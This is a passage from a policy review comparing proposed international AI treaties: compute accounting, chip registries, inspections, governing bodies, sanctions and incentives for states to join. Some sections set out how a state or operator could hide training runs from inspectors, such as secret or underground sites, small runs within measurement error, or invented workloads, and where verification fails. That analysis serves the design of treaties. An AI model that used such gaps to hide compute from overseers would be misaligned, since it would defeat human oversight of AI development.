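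If those figures held for the whole site in the example, which nobody has tested, 41% of capacity would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the inspectors thought the chips had performed in total. With all the additional checks and assumptions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit fell to 5.9%, or 4.6 × 10^24 operations. That would rule out a secret run above the EU's threshold but not one above the institute's cap. The lower limit holds only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which no method ready for use can reliably determine, and if the hidden work resembles one of two examples that the researchers measured.

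A power meter is much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. An account of compute use should draw on evidence of both, and on re-running the work.

Re-running can also expose an operator who invents work to account for the gap. If the operator in the example declared 3.1 × 10^25 operations but invented 1.1 × 10^25 of them, about 35% of the declared work would be false. Ten random checks would then have a 99% chance of including some of it. Inspectors would still have to recognise the false work when they re-ran it, which Baker and colleagues warn may require further tests.

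### Hidden data centres

Accounting at known sites doesn't help if a state has a secret one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings. Searching is becoming less useful because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

The largest gap in a chip registry is probably the chips that already exist. The institute estimates that the H100s smuggled into China could fill at least ten sites like the one in the example.

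Large sites are hard to hide during construction. They need a strong power supply, cooling equipment and many specialised parts, so satellite images and suppliers' records can reveal them. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. But 1,000 need at most 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Inspectors can also visit known data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

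*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible and would be hard to find once built. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction. A state that wanted to cheat would be more likely to build underground, where maintenance is easier.

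### Could inspectors make up for unfinished technology?

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They argued that more physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but visits could begin immediately.

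They also suggest a way to prevent large training runs without looking at any code. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions requires little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. At 40% of full speed, one group would need about 226 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than six years to perform 10^25. The method would suit a cap of 10^25, but a cap of 10^24 would require smaller groups. It needs only minor changes to existing equipment, though the site could no longer carry out even approved large training runs.

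Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given enough political will. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They doubt that today's technical layers would stop a determined state, and they expect the layers based on people to provide only some assurance in the meantime.

The two reports differ mainly in how much access they assume inspectors will have. Inspectors can easily count and watch chips. But to learn what the chips are calculating without new technology, they would have to see code and data, which companies most want to protect. Physical inspection can therefore replace immature technology for checking how many chips a state has, or for confirming a complete shutdown, when inspectors can see that the chips are unplugged. It can replace it for checking how a state uses its chips only if governments accept a much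 greater loss of secrecy than they have so far.

### Which rules could the parties check?

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of rule, based on the evidence above. The "now" column assumes that both sides admit inspectors.

| Rule | Now | Later, if the technology works | Hardly at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The size of declared sites; whether staff recognise what the declaration describes | Whether the declared training run produced the model | Whether the declaration omits a small project |
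| Testing | Results, if an institute's staff can work inside the company | Results for a rival's model, without access to its weights | Whether a company has a small model that it never submitted |
| Release limits | Whether a model is on sale or open for download; whether its safeguards resist simple attacks | Whether the weights have stayed at approved sites | What people do with weights they have already copied |
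| Training cap | How many chips are at declared sites; whether a site has shut down | Whether a working site kept to the cap, within a few per cent of its capacity | A run of about 10^24 FLOP on hidden chips |
| Limits on research | What staff say in interviews | Large experiments on declared chips | New ideas, and experiments on ordinary computers |

The wording of a rule affects how much inspectors need to know. To check a limit on the number of chips a state may own, they have to find all the chips but don't need to know how the owners use them. If a rule requires a company to do something, such as run a particular test, inspectors need evidence only that it did. A training cap is much harder to check because inspectors have to show that no training anywhere exceeded it.

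A first agreement might require declarations and tests and limit the growth of each side's stock of chips, while researchers try out sensors and taps at a few sites. The parties could add a training cap once their accounting of compute was accurate enough to check a cap of that size. A state that believes superintelligence is only a year or two away would find this too slow and would have to accept either weak checks or very intrusive ones.

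### Small training runs

All the technical layers work best on large projects. A small project may employ too few people to produce a whistleblower, and its power use can be smaller than the error in measuring a large site's. Security features in chips and the most thorough network taps might still detect a small project, but they are the furthest from ready.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, does not cover consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. It leaves for further research whether people could use them to break an agreement. Inspecting them would mean checking homes and offices, which few governments would accept.

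This problem will grow as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could prevent any particular ability indefinitely. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. That aim is reasonable for testing and release limits but fits less well with a halt lasting decades.

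### When the evidence is unclear

Most warnings will be false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but inspectors couldn't investigate each one. They could instead look for alarms from many chips at the same time, since a large training run would need many chips at once.

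Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for unclear findings. For the gap in the compute account, they might work like this:

1. The inspectors ask for an explanation, and the operator shows records of a 32-day shutdown for repairs.
2. If the records look doubtful, the inspectors re-run more of the declared work and interview the repair staff.
3. If doubt remains, they ask for more access than the agreement normally allows, such as a chance to read some of the code.
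4. In an extreme case, they demand that the site shut down while they investigate.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that nobody gains from a series of small, unclear violations.

The early steps take little effort and should settle most cases. They work better if the parties have a standing expert commission that routinely handles such questions, as some arms control treaties do, because asking for an explanation then doesn't amount to an accusation. The later steps burden even an honest operator, which gives it a reason to keep good records. They also let a hostile inspector disrupt a competitor, so an agreement should state how much evidence a shutdown requires and how long it may last.

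### Leaks and surveillance

Inspectors could learn trade secrets or military plans, and their equipment could hide tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, published designs for sensors and taps. The operator could take apart randomly chosen devices, and none would connect to the internet. Inspectors would read the results on site, with an escort.

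The parties could build a sealed computing facility for examining models and code. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the operator would control the doors and cables and limit how much information left the building. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", nobody can use it to carry out Heron-3's 400 gigabytes of weights. However, inspectors would learn little from a "fail" about what went wrong. Human inspectors could investigate further but would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because the parties could erase the systems' memory afterwards.

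Re-running a model's answers requires someone to store what users typed, including medical questions and government business. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, but it raises a privacy problem. To limit this, operators could keep a small random sample for a few days, large customers could store their own records, and small customers could be exempt. Keeping only a sample would make fraud harder to detect, so the parties would have to decide how much certainty to give up for privacy.

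A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Some verification tools would give governments new powers as well as new information. Chips that stop working without regular approval would prevent violations, but whoever gave the approval could shut down another country's hospitals and banks by withholding it. A protocol could require several parties to agree before approval is withheld. It could also let each state approve its own chips while the other side watches, which would reveal unapproved use without giving a rival control.

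Governments could also misuse interviews and whistleblower programmes to monitor researchers. Agreed limits on the questions inspectors may ask would help, because employees could tell their employer when an inspector exceeded them. Limiting inspections to sites with thousands of chips would exempt most universities and small companies. That exemption would not be possible under a treaty that banned training above 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors would have to check much smaller sites.

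## How do the main proposals compare, and who would enforce them?

The main proposals differ on who should decide what to do when inspectors find that a state has broken a rule. Some would give the decision to safety institutes or a new agency, and one would give it to the United States and China. Another would require states to stop trading with offenders.

### A treaty that lets institutes pause a model

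Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals and then offer their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would let developers build larger models, with no fixed cap on training, as long as AI safety institutes were satisfied with the results of a series of checks.

The institutes would first set a compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to let an institute, or another public body, examine the model at intervals during its development, with more access than an ordinary user gets. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure work on it stopped. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

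The institutes could also ask for a safety case showing that a risk stays below a set number. Scholefield and colleagues point to a goal of the US nuclear regulator, which is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. That figure would be too high for an AI catastrophe. Suppose that 50 models each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one in any year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years would be:

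1 − 0.9999^(50 × 20) ≈ 0.095

That is almost 10%, so the limit for each model would have to be far lower. Nobody can yet measure such small risks in AI.

The proposal doesn't settle whether one institute could order a pause or several would have to agree. If State B's institute could stop Northlake's Heron-3 by itself, State B could do so to hold back a competitor. If State A's institute had to consent, it could protect Northlake by refusing. A compromise would let any institute order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require a majority to extend it.

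### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the regulation of companies to each state. A new International AI Organization would certify only states that adopt minimum standards in their own law and show that they can enforce them.

The standards might require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would describe a planned model to its home regulator before training it. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies.

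Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a treaty violation usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under this version, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act to prevent it.

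Shipping and aviation already work somewhat like this. The International Maritime Organization audits states but can't punish them. Ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short, which is enough to make most governments care. In aviation, the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulator doesn't meet international standards. States that fail an audit can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people there.

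A customs officer can't tell which AI model wrote a car's software by looking at the car, as a port official can tell a ship's flag. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Open-weight models make enforcement even harder. The best ones are Chinese, so if China stayed uncertified, companies around the world that use them would have to replace them or hide their use.

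The stronger version could also collapse if a country with a large market left. Other states would have much less reason to keep the trade restrictions, and some might leave too.

### A framework convention and a joint laboratory

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a broad convention and lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to preventing concentrations of power. It suggests negotiating one on public safety early.

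The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the world:

- Systems with negligible risk need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets global standards.
- Only an international laboratory may build and run systems with a higher but still tolerable risk.
- Nobody may build systems with an unacceptable risk until researchers find a way to make them safe enough.

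A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would set the boundaries between the tiers. Where scientists disagreed, regulators would act on the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. If estimates of a new model's risk ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, regulators would use one in a hundred. Their decisions would therefore depend heavily on which estimates the commission accepted as reasonable.

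Bilge's draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, uses two compute thresholds to similar effect. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above the lower threshold, and nobody could develop models above the higher one. The laboratory would also study how to align AI with human intentions. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, also calls for a joint safety laboratory and for compute thresholds that fall over time.

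The most centralised proposal is Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits.

### China's new organisation, and other recent plans

China's government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at the same conference where Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The plan encourages governments to test AI for risks and share information about threats, but it is not binding.

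The proposal quickly became a treaty. China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards and that the organisation had yet to settle its leadership.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement (Magliveras, 2026). It covers only civilian AI. The organisation is meant to help members build up their AI industries, match suppliers with buyers, and coordinate rules and technical standards. It is also meant to address AI's risks, but Magliveras describes no duty to test models, disclose them or admit inspectors.

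A council of all the members will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of the members must attend. With 29 members, a meeting needs 20 states, and 14 of those could pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two states could then hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other might decide alone.

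Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually adopt binding rules and influence the work of the United Nations, though he expects the European Union and other Western states to stay out. For now, it gives China and many developing countries a place to agree on standards. It can't reassure the United States about Chinese models because it has no power to inspect them.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, released in January 2026, sets out a multi-year roadmap for the dialogue that the UN General Assembly created. Its six intended results include a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a way for different national rules to work together.

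*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. A shared project would make its members less dependent on American companies and give them more weight in negotiations, but it would also add another developer to the race. This would conflict with efforts to limit the race unless the project accepted the same limits as everyone else.

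### The proposals side by side

The table also includes MacCarthy and Schonander's 2026 plan for cooperation between American and Chinese specialists. The entries for Bilge's draft come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues. A dash means that the review, or the outline of the UN roadmap, lists no measure of that kind.

| Proposal | Coverage | Disclosure | Testing | Restrictions | Verification | Governing body | Penalty |
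|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Civilian and military models above a threshold that institutes set | Cloud companies report customers' compute use | By public bodies during development; private audits of security and management | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Chip sales records, remote monitoring, inspections | Network of AI safety institutes | States stop the project; none set for a state that refuses |
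| Bilge's draft | Models above a compute threshold | — | — | Joint laboratory only, then a ban at a higher threshold | — | International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission | — |
| Certification of states, 2023 | Civilian frontier models, their developers and large data centres | Plans go to the home regulator before training | By the company or outsiders | Licences; limits on access to models | Audits of states; home regulators check companies | International AI Organization | Loss of certificate and trade |
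| Framework convention, 2024 | Four tiers of risk | Set by licence standards | Outside evaluation for a licence | Joint laboratory for the third tier; ban on the fourth | Monitoring of states and companies | Council, with four supporting bodies | Sanctions that the council chooses |
| PauseAI's proposal, 2024 | General-purpose models above a set size | Developers apply for approval of large training runs | Before release, including by independent testers | No training beyond GPT-4's level unless safety is guaranteed | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | Agency modelled on the IAEA | None set for states; developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models |
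| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, 2025 | Training runs above a threshold; groups of more than 16 H100s | Code, data and compute estimate before training | Inspectors monitor approved runs | Training cap; limits on research | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews | US–China Executive Council | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects |
| China's action plan and organisation, 2025–2026 | Civilian AI, for the organisation | Sharing of good practice | Encouraged by the plan | None | None | Council of members, based in Shanghai | None |
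| UN roadmap, 2026 | Frontier models, for the evaluation framework | — | Common framework for evaluation | — | — | UN Global Dialogue | — |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, 2026 | Urgent risks from American and Chinese AI | Specialists share what they learn | Shared methods | Each state chooses its own | None | No new body | None |

The last three plans are the easiest for governments to accept, largely because they require the least. PauseAI (2024) set its limit at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers passed that level long ago, so the same proposal is now much stricter and would stop all frontier training until someone could guarantee its safety.

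### Who decides, and how fast?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China, to keep decisions fast, and may add other members. In a related draft, *Article III*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the council would have 24 hours to reach consensus on certain changes before deciding by majority vote. With only two members, a majority would require both, so either could still block anything.

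The two governments could therefore respond within a day to a discovery that made training much cheaper, if they agreed. But neither would vote to punish itself, and the other 190 or so countries would be subject to sanctions-backed rules that they had no part in writing. At the launch of the Shanghai organisation, Guterres said that AI can't be "governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

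A network of safety institutes would have more expertise than either a diplomatic council or the General Assembly. It could change a test or a threshold without a new treaty. But the institutes belong to governments, so their staff would face pressure whenever a decision affected a domestic company. China is not in the existing network, and most countries have no institute that could join.

A UN agency could give every country a voice. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether their proposed organisation should be one, because the five permanent members of the Security Council have different interests in AI. Those countries' interests were closer on nuclear technology, since all five wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its treaty, which would give it great legitimacy but might take many years.

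Trager and colleagues also consider a private nonprofit, like the one that manages internet domain names. Such bodies often work faster than governments, though states complain that they lack legitimate oversight. The makeup of the board could ease this concern. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI body could do the same for leading AI states while keeping seats for others. A state would gain or lose its reserved seat as its AI industry changed.

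A protocol could assign urgent and lasting decisions to different bodies. A small council might order a pause that would lapse after 60 days unless a wider assembly confirmed it. This would let the council act before a dangerous model spread, while the assembly could stop the leading powers from making an emergency pause permanent.

### Could the enforcer become too powerful?

A body that can stop everyone else from building AI has great power even if it builds none itself, and more if it also runs the only laboratory with the strongest models. Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium to be highly secure and to share its benefits fairly among members. Those are good aims, but a faction that took control of the consortium would have no equal competitor to check it, and countries outside it would have no claim on the benefits.

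Cass-Beggs and colleagues prefer a joint laboratory for risky systems because rival companies and countries may neglect safety to get ahead. It would also be harder to hide a project in a laboratory with staff from many states than in a single company.

Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt a joint laboratory from their treaty's rules. This is a sensible protection whoever runs the laboratory, since its models could be as dangerous as a company's. PauseAI would add a political protection. In a version of its proposal that AI for Less Suffering quotes, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, even a safe one, or object to the values its builders give it. Such a veto would protect minorities better than majority voting, as long as the laboratory could not use the system in secret first.

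The other proposals concentrate power in less obvious ways. Certification would let whoever writes the standards shut a country out of much of world trade. The conditional treaty would give the most say to the few institutes with enough experts to examine a frontier model. Publishing the reasons for each decision, with secrets removed, would at least let outsiders object.

### What could follow a breach?

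Suppose inspectors have established that Northlake trained a large model without declaring it. State A may not have known. The other parties would normally start with consultation, which gives State A a chance to stop the project, punish the company and admit more inspectors. Consultation should be enough if the company deceived its government, but it achieves little if the government ordered the project.

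The next step is usually to cut off chips, models or customers. Losing trade can be a much larger penalty than a fine. If Northlake earned $2 billion a year, 60% of it in certified states abroad, it could lose up to $1.2 billion a year when State A lost its certificate. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. State A's other AI companies would also lose their foreign customers, although they had done nothing wrong, and this would give them a strong reason to press their government to control Northlake.

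Sanctions affect more than the AI industry. The institute's draft lists economic sanctions and visa bans, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have their council choose the measures. A UN-linked agency might refer a case to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a binding penalty there, so this route works mainly against states that have neither a veto nor a close ally with one.

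The institute's draft would also allow its members to disrupt a superintelligence project if other measures failed. No other proposal in the table openly lists this option. A state that expects a project to kill everyone may want to attack it whatever the treaty allows, and the target would probably see the attack as an act of war.

| Response | A small state | A rival power | A private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
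| Consultation | Works well, especially with technical help | Works for accidents; weak against deliberate cheating | Its regulator can demand answers by law |
| Loss of chips and models | Severe, since it probably makes neither | Weakens as it builds its own | Severe if it rents its chips |
| Loss of customers | Severe if it exports AI services | Costly for both sides | Often worse than a fine |
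| Sanctions and visa bans | Strong, unless a large ally helps it | Likely to bring retaliation | Can reach its managers and investors |
| Disruption or force | Could work, at a high political cost | Could start a war between nuclear powers | Unnecessary if its own state will close it |

None of these penalties is reliable against a rival power. Between the United States and China, the main penalty for a violation is that the other side would stop complying too. That threat works only if each side detects a violation before the violator gains a decisive lead, so verification matters more between rivals than the list of punishments.

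*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a way to prevent some violations instead of punishing them. States would agree to use AI agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. If an official told such an agent to plan a forbidden training run, it would refuse. The other side would still have to confirm that the state had no ordinary agents doing the same work, which is at least as hard as the other checks on software.

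### What could make states join?

Market access is the main reward under certification, and it becomes more valuable as more states join. A state that exports AI services gains little from joining a group of five small economies, but would lose a lot by staying out if the United States, China and the European Union were all members. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those tied to trade and finance did better. This supports linking certification to market access, but it doesn't prove that trade rules made the difference, since governments may have been more committed to those treaties from the start.

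Poorer states may care more about getting AI than about selling it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, so access to a model alone would not help everyone. They propose that governments promise to share the gains before anyone knows who will receive them. One idea they cite, the Windfall Clause, would have companies donate their profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. No company makes that much profit, so agreeing now would cost nothing, but a small state couldn't count on receiving anything soon.

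China is already making developing countries a more immediate offer, with Xi promising them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If a hundred countries shared the places equally, each would get ten a year, which is useful for a small ministry but hardly enough to change a country's position on frontier AI.

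A protocol could appeal to states that are badly protected against AI-assisted attacks by offering early warnings, software repairs or vetted use of a strong cybersecurity model. The institute's draft promises unspecified security benefits and access to computing for permitted work. Trager and colleagues' organisation would monitor companies on behalf of states that can't afford their own regulator. A small state could then meet the standards at modest cost, and other governments would have some reason to trust the results.

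A rival power such as China needs none of this help, because it has its own models, chips and customers. Its strongest reason to join is therefore that the United States would accept the same limits. The United States would likewise want China to accept them. Access to chips could be an additional reward, though the Chinese government has shown limited interest in the chips now on offer.

Private firms don't sign treaties, but they can persuade their governments to reject one. A firm might support certification if passing one set of tests let it sell in every member state and its competitors faced the same rules. It would oppose a joint laboratory that took over its best product. A start-up may fear that large developers can afford licences more easily, which is a good reason to base fees and paperwork on a firm's size.

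Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits more promising incentives than joint research. That seems right for most states, but neither kind of incentive would persuade a government that expects to win the AI race outright.

### Could existing institutions do the job?

Scholefield and colleagues review proposals by Klein and Patrick and by Roberts and others to build on existing organisations instead of creating a new one. Different groups of states would work through different bodies, from the G7 and the UN to technical standards committees. Klein and Patrick expect this to produce mainly soft law at first.

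This approach lets governments act without waiting for the slowest country and drop a rule that turns out badly. Technical standards can also have real force if national laws refer to them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission already have a joint committee on AI. Kristina Fort, another researcher in the review, thinks safety institutes could write standards faster, though other states might see them as less legitimate.

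Soft law has also produced much of what is already in place. AI companies have published safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models without a treaty requiring them to. States can set up new organisations without a treaty too, as they did with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections.

A precise voluntary standard that companies follow may protect people better than a binding treaty that is vague and not in force. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the Council of Europe's convention to have limited effect because of its exemptions. Magliveras found in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

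Soft law is weak when following a rule requires a large sacrifice. A developer may accept outside testing until the testers want to delay its most valuable product. Supporters point to climate policy, where many institutions work side by side. But that system includes binding treaties as well as voluntary agreements, and global emissions have still risen since governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Existing institutions should be enough for shared tests, incident reports and technical standards, but it is hard to see them making two rivals stop training runs that each expects will put it ahead.

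### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Most of the plans that would restrict frontier models use training compute as a first filter, call for someone other than the developer to examine risky models, and rely on states to enforce the rules against companies. Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI and the institute's draft all treat the United States and China as essential.

The proposals conflict over what a developer may do after crossing the threshold. Under certification, the developer needs a licence, while under the conditional treaty it may continue unless the institutes object. Bilge would transfer the work to a joint laboratory, and the institute's draft would stop it. These rules can't all apply to the same model at once, but a framework convention could move a model from one rule to another as evidence changed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues imagine one future in which safety research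 succeeds and almost nothing needs the joint laboratory. In another, AI advances quickly without reliable controls, and even the laboratory holds back from development.

Much of this conflict comes from different estimates of the danger. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove a risk of human extinction but delay medical advances that would save 5 million lives a year, resulting in 50 million deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, removing a 0.1% risk would save 8 million lives on average, so the halt would do more harm than good. If the risk were 10%, the halt would save 800 million. These figures are invented and leave out future generations, but they show why people with similar values can support very different treaties.

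Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimate of the risk. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect arms control to take longer, while Scholefield and colleagues want to include it because military models can be dangerous too. A small state may want a vote in a UN agency however likely a catastrophe is, and the United States may refuse to give it one. Better tests could narrow disagreements about risk, but governments would still have to negotiate who makes the decisions.
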